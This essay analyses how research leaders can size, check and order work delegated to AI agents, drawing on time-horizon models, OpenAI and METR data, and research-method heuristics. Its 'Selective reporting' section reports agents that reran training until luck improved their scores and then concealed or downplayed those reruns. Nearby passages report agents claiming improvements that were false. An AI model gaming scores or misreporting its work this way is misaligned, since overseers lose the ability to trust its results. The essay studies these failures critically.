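A horizon gives the success rate at only one task length. To estimate the rate at other lengths, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If the agent's horizon is h hours, its chance of completing a t-hour task is then 0.5^(t/h). With a 27-hour horizon, it would complete half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks.

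Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work might not manage two days. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Requiring high reliability also shortens the horizon a great deal. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the 80% horizon is about 9 hours and the 99% horizon is about 23 minutes.

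The formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. For the best model of early 2025, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. That is 0.25 times the 50% horizon, fairly close to the predicted 0.32.

Under this model, splitting a task does not by itself make it more likely to succeed. The proxy study in the data-mixture project takes 40 hours of skilled work. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete it in one piece with probability 0.5^(40/27), or about 36%. If the leader divides it into ten parts of four hours, each part succeeds with probability 0.5^(4/27), or about 90.2%. But the study needs all ten parts, and the probability that they all succeed is 0.902¹⁰, again about 36%, because there are still 40 hours of work in which something can go wrong.

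Whether the hazard is constant is disputed. Zhao quotes a 2026 post in which Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, splitting a task without checking the parts would lower the chance of success, because each part would begin with its riskiest stretch. Suppose the probability of success is 0.5^((t/h)^0.7), which implies a moderately declining hazard. With a 27-hour horizon, an agent would complete the whole 40-hour study 40% of the time, but all ten unchecked parts only 16% of the time.

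Zhao replies that a time-horizon curve can't show whether the hazard declines within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent's horizon is one hour on half of all tasks and nine hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on each. It would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that fitted the one-hour result would predict only 5% at nine hours. An analyst who combined the two kinds of task would wrongly conclude that the hazard declines during a task.

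Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which were the same at both lengths. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. If research tasks behave similarly, each part becomes somewhat easier when an agent receives it alone, so splitting would help a little even without checks.

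### Checking and retrying each part

Splitting a task is much more useful when someone checks each part before the work continues. Once a part passes its check, a later failure doesn't force the agent to redo it, just as Hora doesn't have to rebuild his finished subassemblies in Simon's parable.

If a part succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it takes 1/p attempts on average. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would need about 2.8 attempts at the whole 40-hour study, equivalent to 112 hours of human work. If the study were split into ten parts and each part were checked, the agent would need about 1.1 attempts per part, or 44 hours in total. But the leader's time is often more valuable than the agent's, so the leader also has to count the time spent writing briefs and checking parts.

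Suppose each brief takes half an hour to write, and each check takes 10% of the time a person would need to do that part. For n equal parts:

- The briefs take 0.5n hours.
- Each part is 40/n hours long, so one check takes 4/n hours.
- Each part needs 1/0.5^(40/(nh)) attempts on average, and the leader checks every attempt.

Checking one attempt at each of the n parts takes 4 hours, at 4/n hours per check, so the expected human time is 0.5n + 4/0.5^(40/(nh)) hours.

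With h = 27, it is best to split the study into three or four parts, which takes about 7 hours of human time. Delegating it in one piece would take nearly 12 hours, mostly because the leader would often spend four hours checking a failed result. Splitting it into twenty parts would take about 14 hours, including ten to write the briefs.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The tasks that researchers delegate at work are usually less tidy. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how its coding agents performed on such tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share that agents completed without human intervention:

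| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat the two-to-four-hour tasks as three hours long, a 46% success rate implies h = 3 × ln(0.5)/ln(0.46), or about 2.7 hours. This is a tenth of METR's figure, and it considerably changes the best plan for the proxy study.

| Number of parts | Length of each part | Human time if h = 27 | Human time if h = 2.7 |
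|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 11.7 hours | About 115,000 hours |
| 2 | 20 hours | 7.7 hours | 680 hours |
| 3 | 13.3 hours | 7.1 hours | 124 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours | 7.2 hours | 54 hours |
| 8 | 5 hours | 8.5 hours | 18.4 hours |
| 13 | 3.1 hours | 10.8 hours | 15.3 hours |
| 14 | 2.9 hours | 11.3 hours | 15.3 hours |
| 20 | 2 hours | 14.2 hours | 16.7 hours |

With the shorter horizon, the best plan is 13 or 14 parts and about 15 hours. When the horizon rises tenfold, from 2.7 to 27 hours, the best length for a part grows only about fourfold, from about 3 hours to about 12.

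Making the parts too large also wastes more time than making them too small. A leader who trusts the 27-hour figure and chooses four parts would spend 54 hours if the true horizon were 2.7 hours, which is longer than doing the study personally. A leader who chooses 13 parts when the true horizon is 27 hours wastes less than four hours. Someone unsure of an agent's horizon should therefore start with small parts and make them larger if the agent does well.

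The constant-hazard model doesn't fit OpenAI's two October figures especially well. It predicts that doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% at about three hours should become 21% at about six. OpenAI reported 35%, which implies a horizon of about four hours and a best plan of ten or eleven parts. The hazard may decline during a task, or researchers may delegate a long task only when they expect the agent to succeed.

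The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers changed the mix of tasks they delegated, so stronger models and better choices of task could both have contributed to the improvement since March. Agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models. A team could therefore give its agents much larger pieces of some kinds of work than of others.

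### How often people have to intervene

An unassisted success rate leaves out tasks that an agent completes after a person corrects or redirects it. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, and that more complex tasks needed more steering. Agents therefore completed more than twice as many tasks in that range as they completed without intervention.

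The sizing formula assumes that every failure means starting the part again, so it doesn't account for interventions. In practice, a leader who notices after an hour that an agent is using the wrong dataset can correct it in a minute. Being able to intervene makes larger parts more attractive, but somebody has to watch the agent, and the formula doesn't include that time either. OpenAI's figures don't show whether a typical intervention was a one-line correction or an hour of debugging.

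### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that retries are independent, meaning an agent that failed once is as likely as before to succeed on the next attempt. METR's data contradict this. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that every run had the same outcome for 83% of the model and task combinations in METR's data. If runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

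Retrying is therefore less useful than the formula suggests. If a third of parts were impossible for an agent, however many times it tried, a leader with 13 parts would expect to get stuck on about four and would have about a half-percent chance of completing them all. After two or three failures on the same part, it makes more sense to rewrite the brief, divide the part further or give it to a person than to run it again.

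It also assumes that checks are reliable. Suppose the leader accepts one in ten failed results. With a 27-hour horizon and four parts, the chance that all the accepted results are right is about 89%. With a 2.7-hour horizon and 13 parts, it drops to about 23%, because the agent produces many more failures for the leader to catch. A weak agent needs better checks as well as smaller tasks, but research results are hard to verify.

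The assumed half hour for each brief is probably too short for work that needs a lot of context. If each brief takes two hours, the best plan has fewer parts: two when the horizon is 27 hours and eight when it is 2.7 hours. Longer checks favor more parts, because a failure in a long part wastes a long check. If checking takes 30% of the working time, the best plan for a 27-hour horizon has five or six parts.

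The calculation is less sensitive to the dispute over the hazard. Under the declining hazard described earlier, the best plan for an agent with a 27-hour horizon still has three or four parts and takes about 7.6 hours. Possible errors in METR's measurements wouldn't change the plan much either. It would have five or six parts if the horizon were 2.3 times shorter, and two if it were 2.3 times longer.

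Splitting also stops helping much below a certain task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for the models. Dividing a half-hour task into five-minute tasks would therefore mean writing more briefs without making each task much more likely to succeed.

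### Can a long task become several short ones?

A more basic assumption is that 40 hours of work can be split into separate parts at all. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because different people could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another problem and makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

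Several short efforts might not replace a long one of this kind. If 13 agents each spend three hours on a difficult bug, every agent after the first has to reconstruct what the earlier ones learned, as the players in Ought's relay experiment did. This raises the total above 40 hours, and the later agents may still miss something that a single worker would have remembered.

A leader can avoid much of this loss by keeping the same worker and checking its work between parts. In the proxy study, one agent could prepare the training scripts, stop for a check, train the smallest models, stop again, and then continue to the larger ones, keeping its notes and logs throughout. This fits Anthropic's advice against handing successive phases to different agents, and it shortens the briefs. If continuing after a check takes only six minutes of new instructions, the work is best split into about 25 parts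 for an agent with a 2.7-hour horizon, and total human time falls from about 15 hours to 8.5. However, an agent that keeps its context may also keep a mistaken belief, so a leader might still want a fresh agent to review the final trend.

Agents can sometimes complete projects far beyond their measured horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, each of which would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the horizons alone suggested. All three projects were very well specified. A compiler is also unusually easy to check because an agent can run thousands of test programs and see which ones fail. This lets the agent divide and check its own work without waiting for anyone.

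### Why are the internal horizons so much shorter?

The gap between METR's figures and OpenAI's has led to a dispute about what time horizons mean. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam converted scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into estimated METR horizons. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google for the same models. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

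A comparison at the frontier gave a larger ratio. The estimated horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's, which would put OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts a much longer 80% horizon, about 52 minutes if the 50% horizon is 2.7 hours. So agents at OpenAI seem to fail on many short tasks too, for reasons that have little to do with length.

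One possible reason is that some tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to make an idea work when it can't. A benchmark designer would normally remove such tasks, but at work nobody knows in advance which ones are impossible. Even a few would shorten the 80% horizon a great deal. If an agent had a 27-hour horizon on possible tasks, but 15% of the tasks it received were impossible, its 80% horizon would fall from about 9 hours to 2.4. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

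Impossible tasks explain less of the gap at 50% success. With 15% of tasks impossible, the same agent would still have a 50% horizon of about 21 hours. To bring it down to 2.7 hours, about 46% of the tasks would have to be impossible, which seems too many for impossible tasks to be the whole explanation.

Task selection probably contributes to the gap as well. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which holds the success rate down. METR's suite is also selective, since it contains mostly tasks that a program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their results as a whole, so that part of the gap reflects a real weakness that a leader will run into.

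The two organisations also measure human time differently. METR times outside contractors who have little context, while OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long a task would take a person. If the classifier's estimates reflect the speed of OpenAI's own researchers, a "three-hour" task might take an outsider much longer, as the issues from METR's code repository did. Some of the difference between 27 and 2.7 hours could then come from how each organisation measures human time. The gap may also vary between companies, because the strongest public models don't all come from OpenAI and Google.

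These explanations matter less to a project planner than the success rate on similar tasks in their own team. Impossible tasks and vague instructions will affect the next project too, whether or not anyone blames the agent for them. The data-mixture team could record the estimated length and result of its next 30 delegated tasks, then use those records to decide how large later tasks should be. Thirty tasks would give only a rough estimate of the horizon, but that would be enough to distinguish 3 hours from 27.

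### A million checked steps

MAKER, a system that Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described in November 2025, splits a task into extremely small steps and checks each one. The researchers tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that got 99.8% of its moves right would make about 2,000 mistakes in that many moves.

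MAKER uses separate language-model calls for each move. Each call receives the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, but not the earlier history. MAKER samples each move repeatedly and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by a set number of votes. It also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these often indicate that the model has become confused. With a required lead of three votes, MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

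Such a small lead is enough because each extra vote required makes errors much rarer. If each vote is independently right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k), where k is the required lead. For p = 0.998, raising the lead by one vote makes an error at any one step about 500 times less likely. The chance of a perfect solution is almost zero with a lead of one, about 1.5% with a lead of two, and about 99% with a lead of three. The whole puzzle takes only about three million calls, or three for each move.

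Voting replaces a human check here, but it works only if the mistakes are mostly independent. If the model consistently made the same mistake in some position, extra votes would confirm the error. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide, because a complete brief for any move fits in a few lines and the researchers supplied the strategy. Parts of the proxy study are similar. Its 24 training runs share one script, and a program can check that each run used the right data and finished. Fitting and interpreting the trend is different, because an odd result may depend on the history of every run, and several agents without that history could easily agree on the wrong explanation.

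## Which experiment should follow an unclear or negative result?

When a machine-learning experiment fails, the score alone rarely shows why. Suppose that in the data-mixture project's proxy study, a mixture with more scientific text scores 0.2 points below the current one. Extra scientific text may not help. But a faulty script may have damaged the new data, the learning rate may suit the old mixture better, the models may be too small to benefit from such text, or the difference may be noise. Each explanation calls for a different next experiment, and the team has time for only a few.

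### Why a failed test is ambiguous

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists can't test a hypothesis in isolation. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with background assumptions, such as those about their instruments, so if the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of the assumptions could be wrong. In the proxy study, the team assumes that the code works, that the settings are fair to both mixtures, that small models behave like large ones, and that the difference is bigger than the noise. A bad score shows only that the idea or at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

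In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt recommended a way to narrow down such possibilities, which he called strong inference. Researchers list rival hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. Platt believed that people can learn to do this and that good science depends on doing it systematically, as *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* recounts. In the proxy study, the rivals are the five explanations:

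| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Run the current mixture through the new data script | It no longer gets its usual score |
| Poor tuning | Train both mixtures at a lower and a higher learning rate | Their order changes |
| Too small a scale | Compare the gap at three model sizes | The gap shrinks as the models grow |
| Noise | Train both mixtures with more random seeds | The gap changes sign from seed to seed |
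| Wrong idea | All of the above | The new mixture still does worse |

Duhem's problem applies to these tests too. A gap that shrinks across three model sizes could be noise, so the team shouldn't expect one experiment to settle the question. The team can still work out which explanations are likely and easy to check.

### How much should one failure count?

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose 30% of the ideas a team tries are good. Its test detects a good idea 60% of the time and passes a bad one 10% of the time. For 100 ideas, the expected results are:

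| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 good ideas | 18 | 12 |
| 70 bad ideas | 7 | 63 |

Of the 75 ideas that fail, 12 are good, so a negative result lowers the chance that an idea is good from 30% to 16%, or (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12/0.75. If checking the code first raises the detection rate to 90%, only three good ideas fail, and an idea that fails has a 3 in 66 chance of being good, or about 4.5%.

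How much a failure should count therefore depends on how often the test detects a change that helps. If this detection rate were only 30%, a failure would lower the chance that the change helps from 30% to 25%. Statisticians call such a test underpowered. A team can get some idea of the detection rate by running the test on a change it already knows is helpful. If the test misses that change, its other negative results are weak evidence too.

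### Debug, repeat, scale up or stop

In this example, the code check saves nine of the 12 good ideas that would otherwise fail. Suppose noise, poor tuning and small scale each hide one of the other three. Let q be the chance that a follow-up reveals a good idea, V the value of a good idea in days of the team's work, and c the number of days the follow-up takes. The follow-up is worth doing if qV > c. The team should start with the follow-up that has the highest q/c.

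Each row below assumes that the follow-ups above it didn't help.

| Follow-up | Cost | Chance of revealing a good idea | A good idea must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug the code | 1 day | 9 in 75 | 8 days |
| Repeat with more seeds | Half a day | 1 in 66 | 33 days |
| Retune the settings | 2 days | 1 in 65 | 130 days |
| Scale up | 10 days | 1 in 64 | 640 days |

If a good idea is worth 40 days, the team should debug, repeat and then stop, accepting a 3% chance that it has rejected a good idea. If it is worth 1,000 days, the team should continue to a larger run. A team can therefore drop a small data adjustment fairly quickly but should be slower to give up on something like a new architecture, whose advantage may grow with scale, as the transformer's did.

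The order depends on the figures, which are invented. A team that has used the same code for years might expect few bugs and start by running more seeds. If the gap has been shrinking as the models grow, scaling up becomes more promising.

The table also assumes that the follow-ups don't let any more bad ideas through, but careless reruns would. If the team reran the 66 ideas that still failed after debugging and judged each by its new run alone, about six of the 63 bad ones would pass by luck, along with at most one good one. The team should average the new runs with the old ones instead of keeping the best. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). With σ = 0.3 points, a mixture that is truly 0.3 points better will look worse 24% of the time after one run each, 8% after four and 2% after eight.

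Repeating tests may be a better use of compute than generating more ideas. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, examined systems that repeatedly propose changes to an AI agent's prompts, skills or memories and keep the changes that score higher. Across seven such methods and six models, some proposed changes helped, but the systems were no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones. The difference between methods was also typically smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method.

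Refining an idea can keep producing improvements even as they get smaller. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of AI agents optimising chip designs. An agent's fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of experiments and succeeded about as often as the earlier ones, but produced only 10% of the total gain. On nine of the ten tasks compared, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a team shouldn't keep refining an idea just because it still produces small gains.

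### Steinhardt's ordering rule

A similar calculation can help a team order its tasks before anything has failed. In the essay "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process", the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends that when all parts of a project must succeed, people start with the tasks most likely to reveal failure per unit of time. Many people start with the easiest part instead, and may have to throw that work away if they later find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part.

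Suppose task A takes one week and has a 50% chance of success, while task B takes two weeks and has a 90% chance. If either fails, the project ends.

- Starting with A takes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 weeks on average, because half the time the team never has to do B.
- Starting with B takes 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 weeks.

The project is equally likely to succeed in either order. In general, if tasks 1 and 2 take t₁ and t₂ and succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, task 1 should go first when t₁ + p₁t₂ < t₂ + p₂t₁. This simplifies to (1 − p₁)/t₁ > (1 − p₂)/t₂, where each side is a task's chance of failure divided by its length. Here the values are 0.5 per week for A and 0.05 for B. The same comparison applies to any two neighbouring tasks in a longer plan, so a team can sort any number of independent tasks by this ratio, highest first.

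The rule assumes that the team learns whether a task has failed only at the end. Steinhardt also gives a version for tasks whose failure can become apparent at any moment, with a constant risk like the one in Ord's model of AI agents. In that version, the team sorts tasks by −ln(p)/t, highest first. The two versions can disagree in close cases. Given a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance, the first version puts the short task first, while the second puts the long one first by a small margin. Estimates of these probabilities are too imprecise for such a small difference to matter.

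In the data-mixture project, suppose counting the available text in each domain takes half a day and has a 30% chance of ruling out the new mixture. The proxy study takes five days and has a 50% chance of ruling it out. The count's failure rate is 0.6 per day and the study's is 0.1, so the count should come first, even though the study is more likely to end the project.

A team can often learn whether a task is feasible without finishing it, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. Before preparing a huge dataset, for instance, a researcher can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Before building a difficult component, the researcher can substitute one with an unfair advantage, such as access to the test answers, to see how well the whole system could perform at best. If the system still isn't good enough, the real component isn't worth building.

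Steinhardt also argues that researchers should find out why an idea failed before giving up on it, because a failed experiment tests only one of perhaps a thousand ways to implement the idea. Steinhardt once spent months on a series of approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, although the evidence had been available after a couple of weeks. A team that understands the reason can rule out a whole family of approaches or see how to fix one.

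The evidence that this way of working helps comes mostly from one person's experience. Steinhardt went from making little progress in over a year to completing about one project every four months, but had made other changes too. The rule also assumes a fixed list of tasks. If a task fails but the team can reach the same goal another way, the project continues, and learning about the failure early is less valuable.

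### Anthropic's next-step test

AI models may be able to help researchers choose their next step. Anthropic studied sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude, its AI model, on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a direction that led away from the solution for a while. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. The test covers single decisions during an investigation, unlike tests in which models judge whole research proposals.

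Anthropic's best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researchers' choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had been poor, so these figures don't show that the models have better judgment than the researchers. A model could win by proposing almost any sensible alternative. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the best model won 64% of the time when the researcher's choice was poor and 20% when it was strong, poor choices would have to make up 68% of all moments (d) for the model to match the researchers overall (0.64d + 0.20(1 − d) = 0.5). Real sessions also include many ordinary decisions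 that fit neither group.

Judging with knowledge of what eventually worked adds another bias, because a lucky guess can score well even if the evidence at the time didn't support it. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so some might also have led to detours.

A Claude judge might also prefer answers written by Claude. The 20% result shows that this judge didn't choose Claude every time, but it doesn't rule out a weaker preference. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) compared two AI judges on 30 research papers written by agents. The second judge was more lenient overall, and most of all towards Anthropic's agents. This would fit a judge favouring its own company's models, although the differences between companies could have been chance.

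Both biases affect the level of the scores more than the trend. The scores, which rose from 51% to 64%, are therefore better evidence that the models' judgment is improving than that they choose better than people. Even the trend could be misleading if the judge gives higher scores to the way newer models write.

### How AI agents misread their results

AI agents that run whole projects have to interpret their own results, and they often give up on ideas too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues describe two agents that began with reasonable hypotheses and rejected them after small, underpowered tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. A human researcher who reviewed its paper called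 this conclusion "a huge leap".

Agents can even give up on methods that are known to work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper. Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably learned about the original technique during its own training, tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments had negative results. If someone starts out 95% sure that a method works, and their test has the 60% detection rate from the earlier example, they should still think the method about 63% likely to work after three independent failures. If one bug caused all three failures, they should count as little more than one failure.

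Agents also judge results to be improvements when they aren't. Shi and colleagues compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results for two kinds of task, one of which was the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

| Agent's verdict | Truly improved, speedrun | Truly improved, chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
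| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

On the speedrun, agents were almost always right when they called an experiment a failure, but most of their claimed improvements were false. Running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. Agents built on a false improvement in 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%). In chip design, their verdicts were weak evidence of either success or failure, and one in five experiments they dismissed had beaten the run's previous best.

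One possible cause is that agents don't change their minds easily. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) asked agents to discover simple equations through experiments, and found that they tended to settle on an early hypothesis and interpret new evidence as supporting it, as people learning to do science often do. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs, mostly on problems from chemistry and physics. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records, revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%. These rates may not apply to newer agents, because the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind the current frontier. The rates also depend on an AI model's labelling of the records.

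### Selective reporting

A leader who reads only an agent's final report may not see how many attempts the result took. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes the risk that a research agent will try many variants on the test data and report only the best. In InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol similarly reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Fable 5's technique had not improved performance. After Owen and Bye excluded Sol's reruns and adjusted for its longer training time, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the original paper's gain.

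By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that their agents hid or misrepresented experiments, and the agents readily replaced attractive claims with negative ones. The tasks may explain the difference. InnovationEval gave agents a score to beat, so lucky reruns helped them, whereas Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents open questions. But neither study covered more than a few projects.

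Some false claims come from poor record-keeping. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 submissions had passed an integrity check. They traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values that the agent had taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check, because it would miss 87–95% of these mistakes. In the data-mixture project, the brief could require the worker to name the run behind every number, so that the leader can look up that run.

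*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a more thorough remedy, in which agents keep a register of their hypotheses, tests, evidence and current beliefs. This might not improve their reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around a model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. However, they compared just two general-purpose designs, neither of which required a register, and structured guidance did help the agents in the equation experiments. Even if a register didn't change an agent's beliefs, the leader could use it to see which tests had failed and whether the agent had checked the code before giving up.

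## What happens when researchers direct many coding agents?

Many researchers at frontier AI companies now spend much of the day writing briefs for coding agents and reading the results. The agents save them a lot of work, but each one takes some of their attention, so a project may speed up by much less than its individual tasks do.

### A working day with agents

By May 2026, one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that Claude, working for a day or two with very little help, had produced results that would have been mildly impressive from a junior colleague. A third said that people come up with the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them roughly ten times faster than before. Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, so they don't show how typical these employees are.

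Researchers also delegate debugging. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a short brief and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect. A short brief was enough because Claude could get the missing context from the running jobs and could easily tell whether a job had stopped crashing.

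At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main technical-support channels also fell. An Anthropic employee saw a downside to this kind of change, because small favours had kept colleagues aware of one another. Conversations between researchers can also pass on information that nobody writes down, as they did between the laser laboratories Collins studied.

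OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers run four or more agents at once, including sub-agents, and the number is rising. A person can't keep adding agents, though, because each one needs some of their attention. Suppose an agent works alone for 90 minutes, then waits 30 minutes while the researcher checks the result and writes the next brief. Each agent needs 30 minutes of attention every two hours, so one person can keep four agents busy and finish 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, with no time left for anything else. If the agents become twice as fast, the researcher still finishes only 16 tasks, because each task still takes half an hour of attention. A researcher who wants half the day for planning can run two of the original agents and finish eight tasks.

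Automatic checks can reduce the attention researchers must give each task. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is useful even though it would have missed the other two-thirds.

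People still mostly choose the problems and judge the results. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

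In one Anthropic project, people kept even less of the work for themselves. They asked whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one and wrote the scoring rules. Agents then designed every experiment. The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so someone still had to judge how useful the result was.

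### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices that outside developers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest users' spending in November at up to $23,000 a day, but that figure doesn't show how the median changed after August.

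OpenAI also compares the agents' total running time with human working time. In August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per workday, or roughly one agent each running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. But running time measures only activity, so an agent that spends a day on the wrong dataset adds as much to the total as one that spends a day finding a serious bug.

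In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that time, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by the phases of research in Epoch AI's list. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. The growth in monitoring is surprising given how many of GPT-4's builders helped watch its training run. Agents now usually succeed at checking runs for problems, although noticing that a training error has started to climb is easier than deciding what to change.

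### Why planning uses so few tokens

High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The fraction would be small even if agents did all the planning, so it doesn't show that they are bad at it. Suppose one agent planned the entire data-mixture project in 3,000 tokens, and others wrote 3 million tokens of code, notes and reports to carry it out. Planning would make up 0.1% of the output. Even the most valuable decision in the project might take only one sentence, such as an instruction to drop a mixture.

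OpenAI's figures also cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over. A researcher who decides alone which experiment to run next uses no tokens, whether or not an agent would have chosen better. Researchers may keep such decisions because agents make them badly, because they enjoy making them, or because they have to answer for the outcome.

Some planning was probably also counted under other categories. When Claude decided to test the cluster's settings one at a time, it was planning an investigation, but a classifier could reasonably have labelled the whole session as technical help. To measure how well agents plan, a company would have to ask them for plans and judge the results, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it compared models' next steps with researchers' own.

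### Anthropic's success rates

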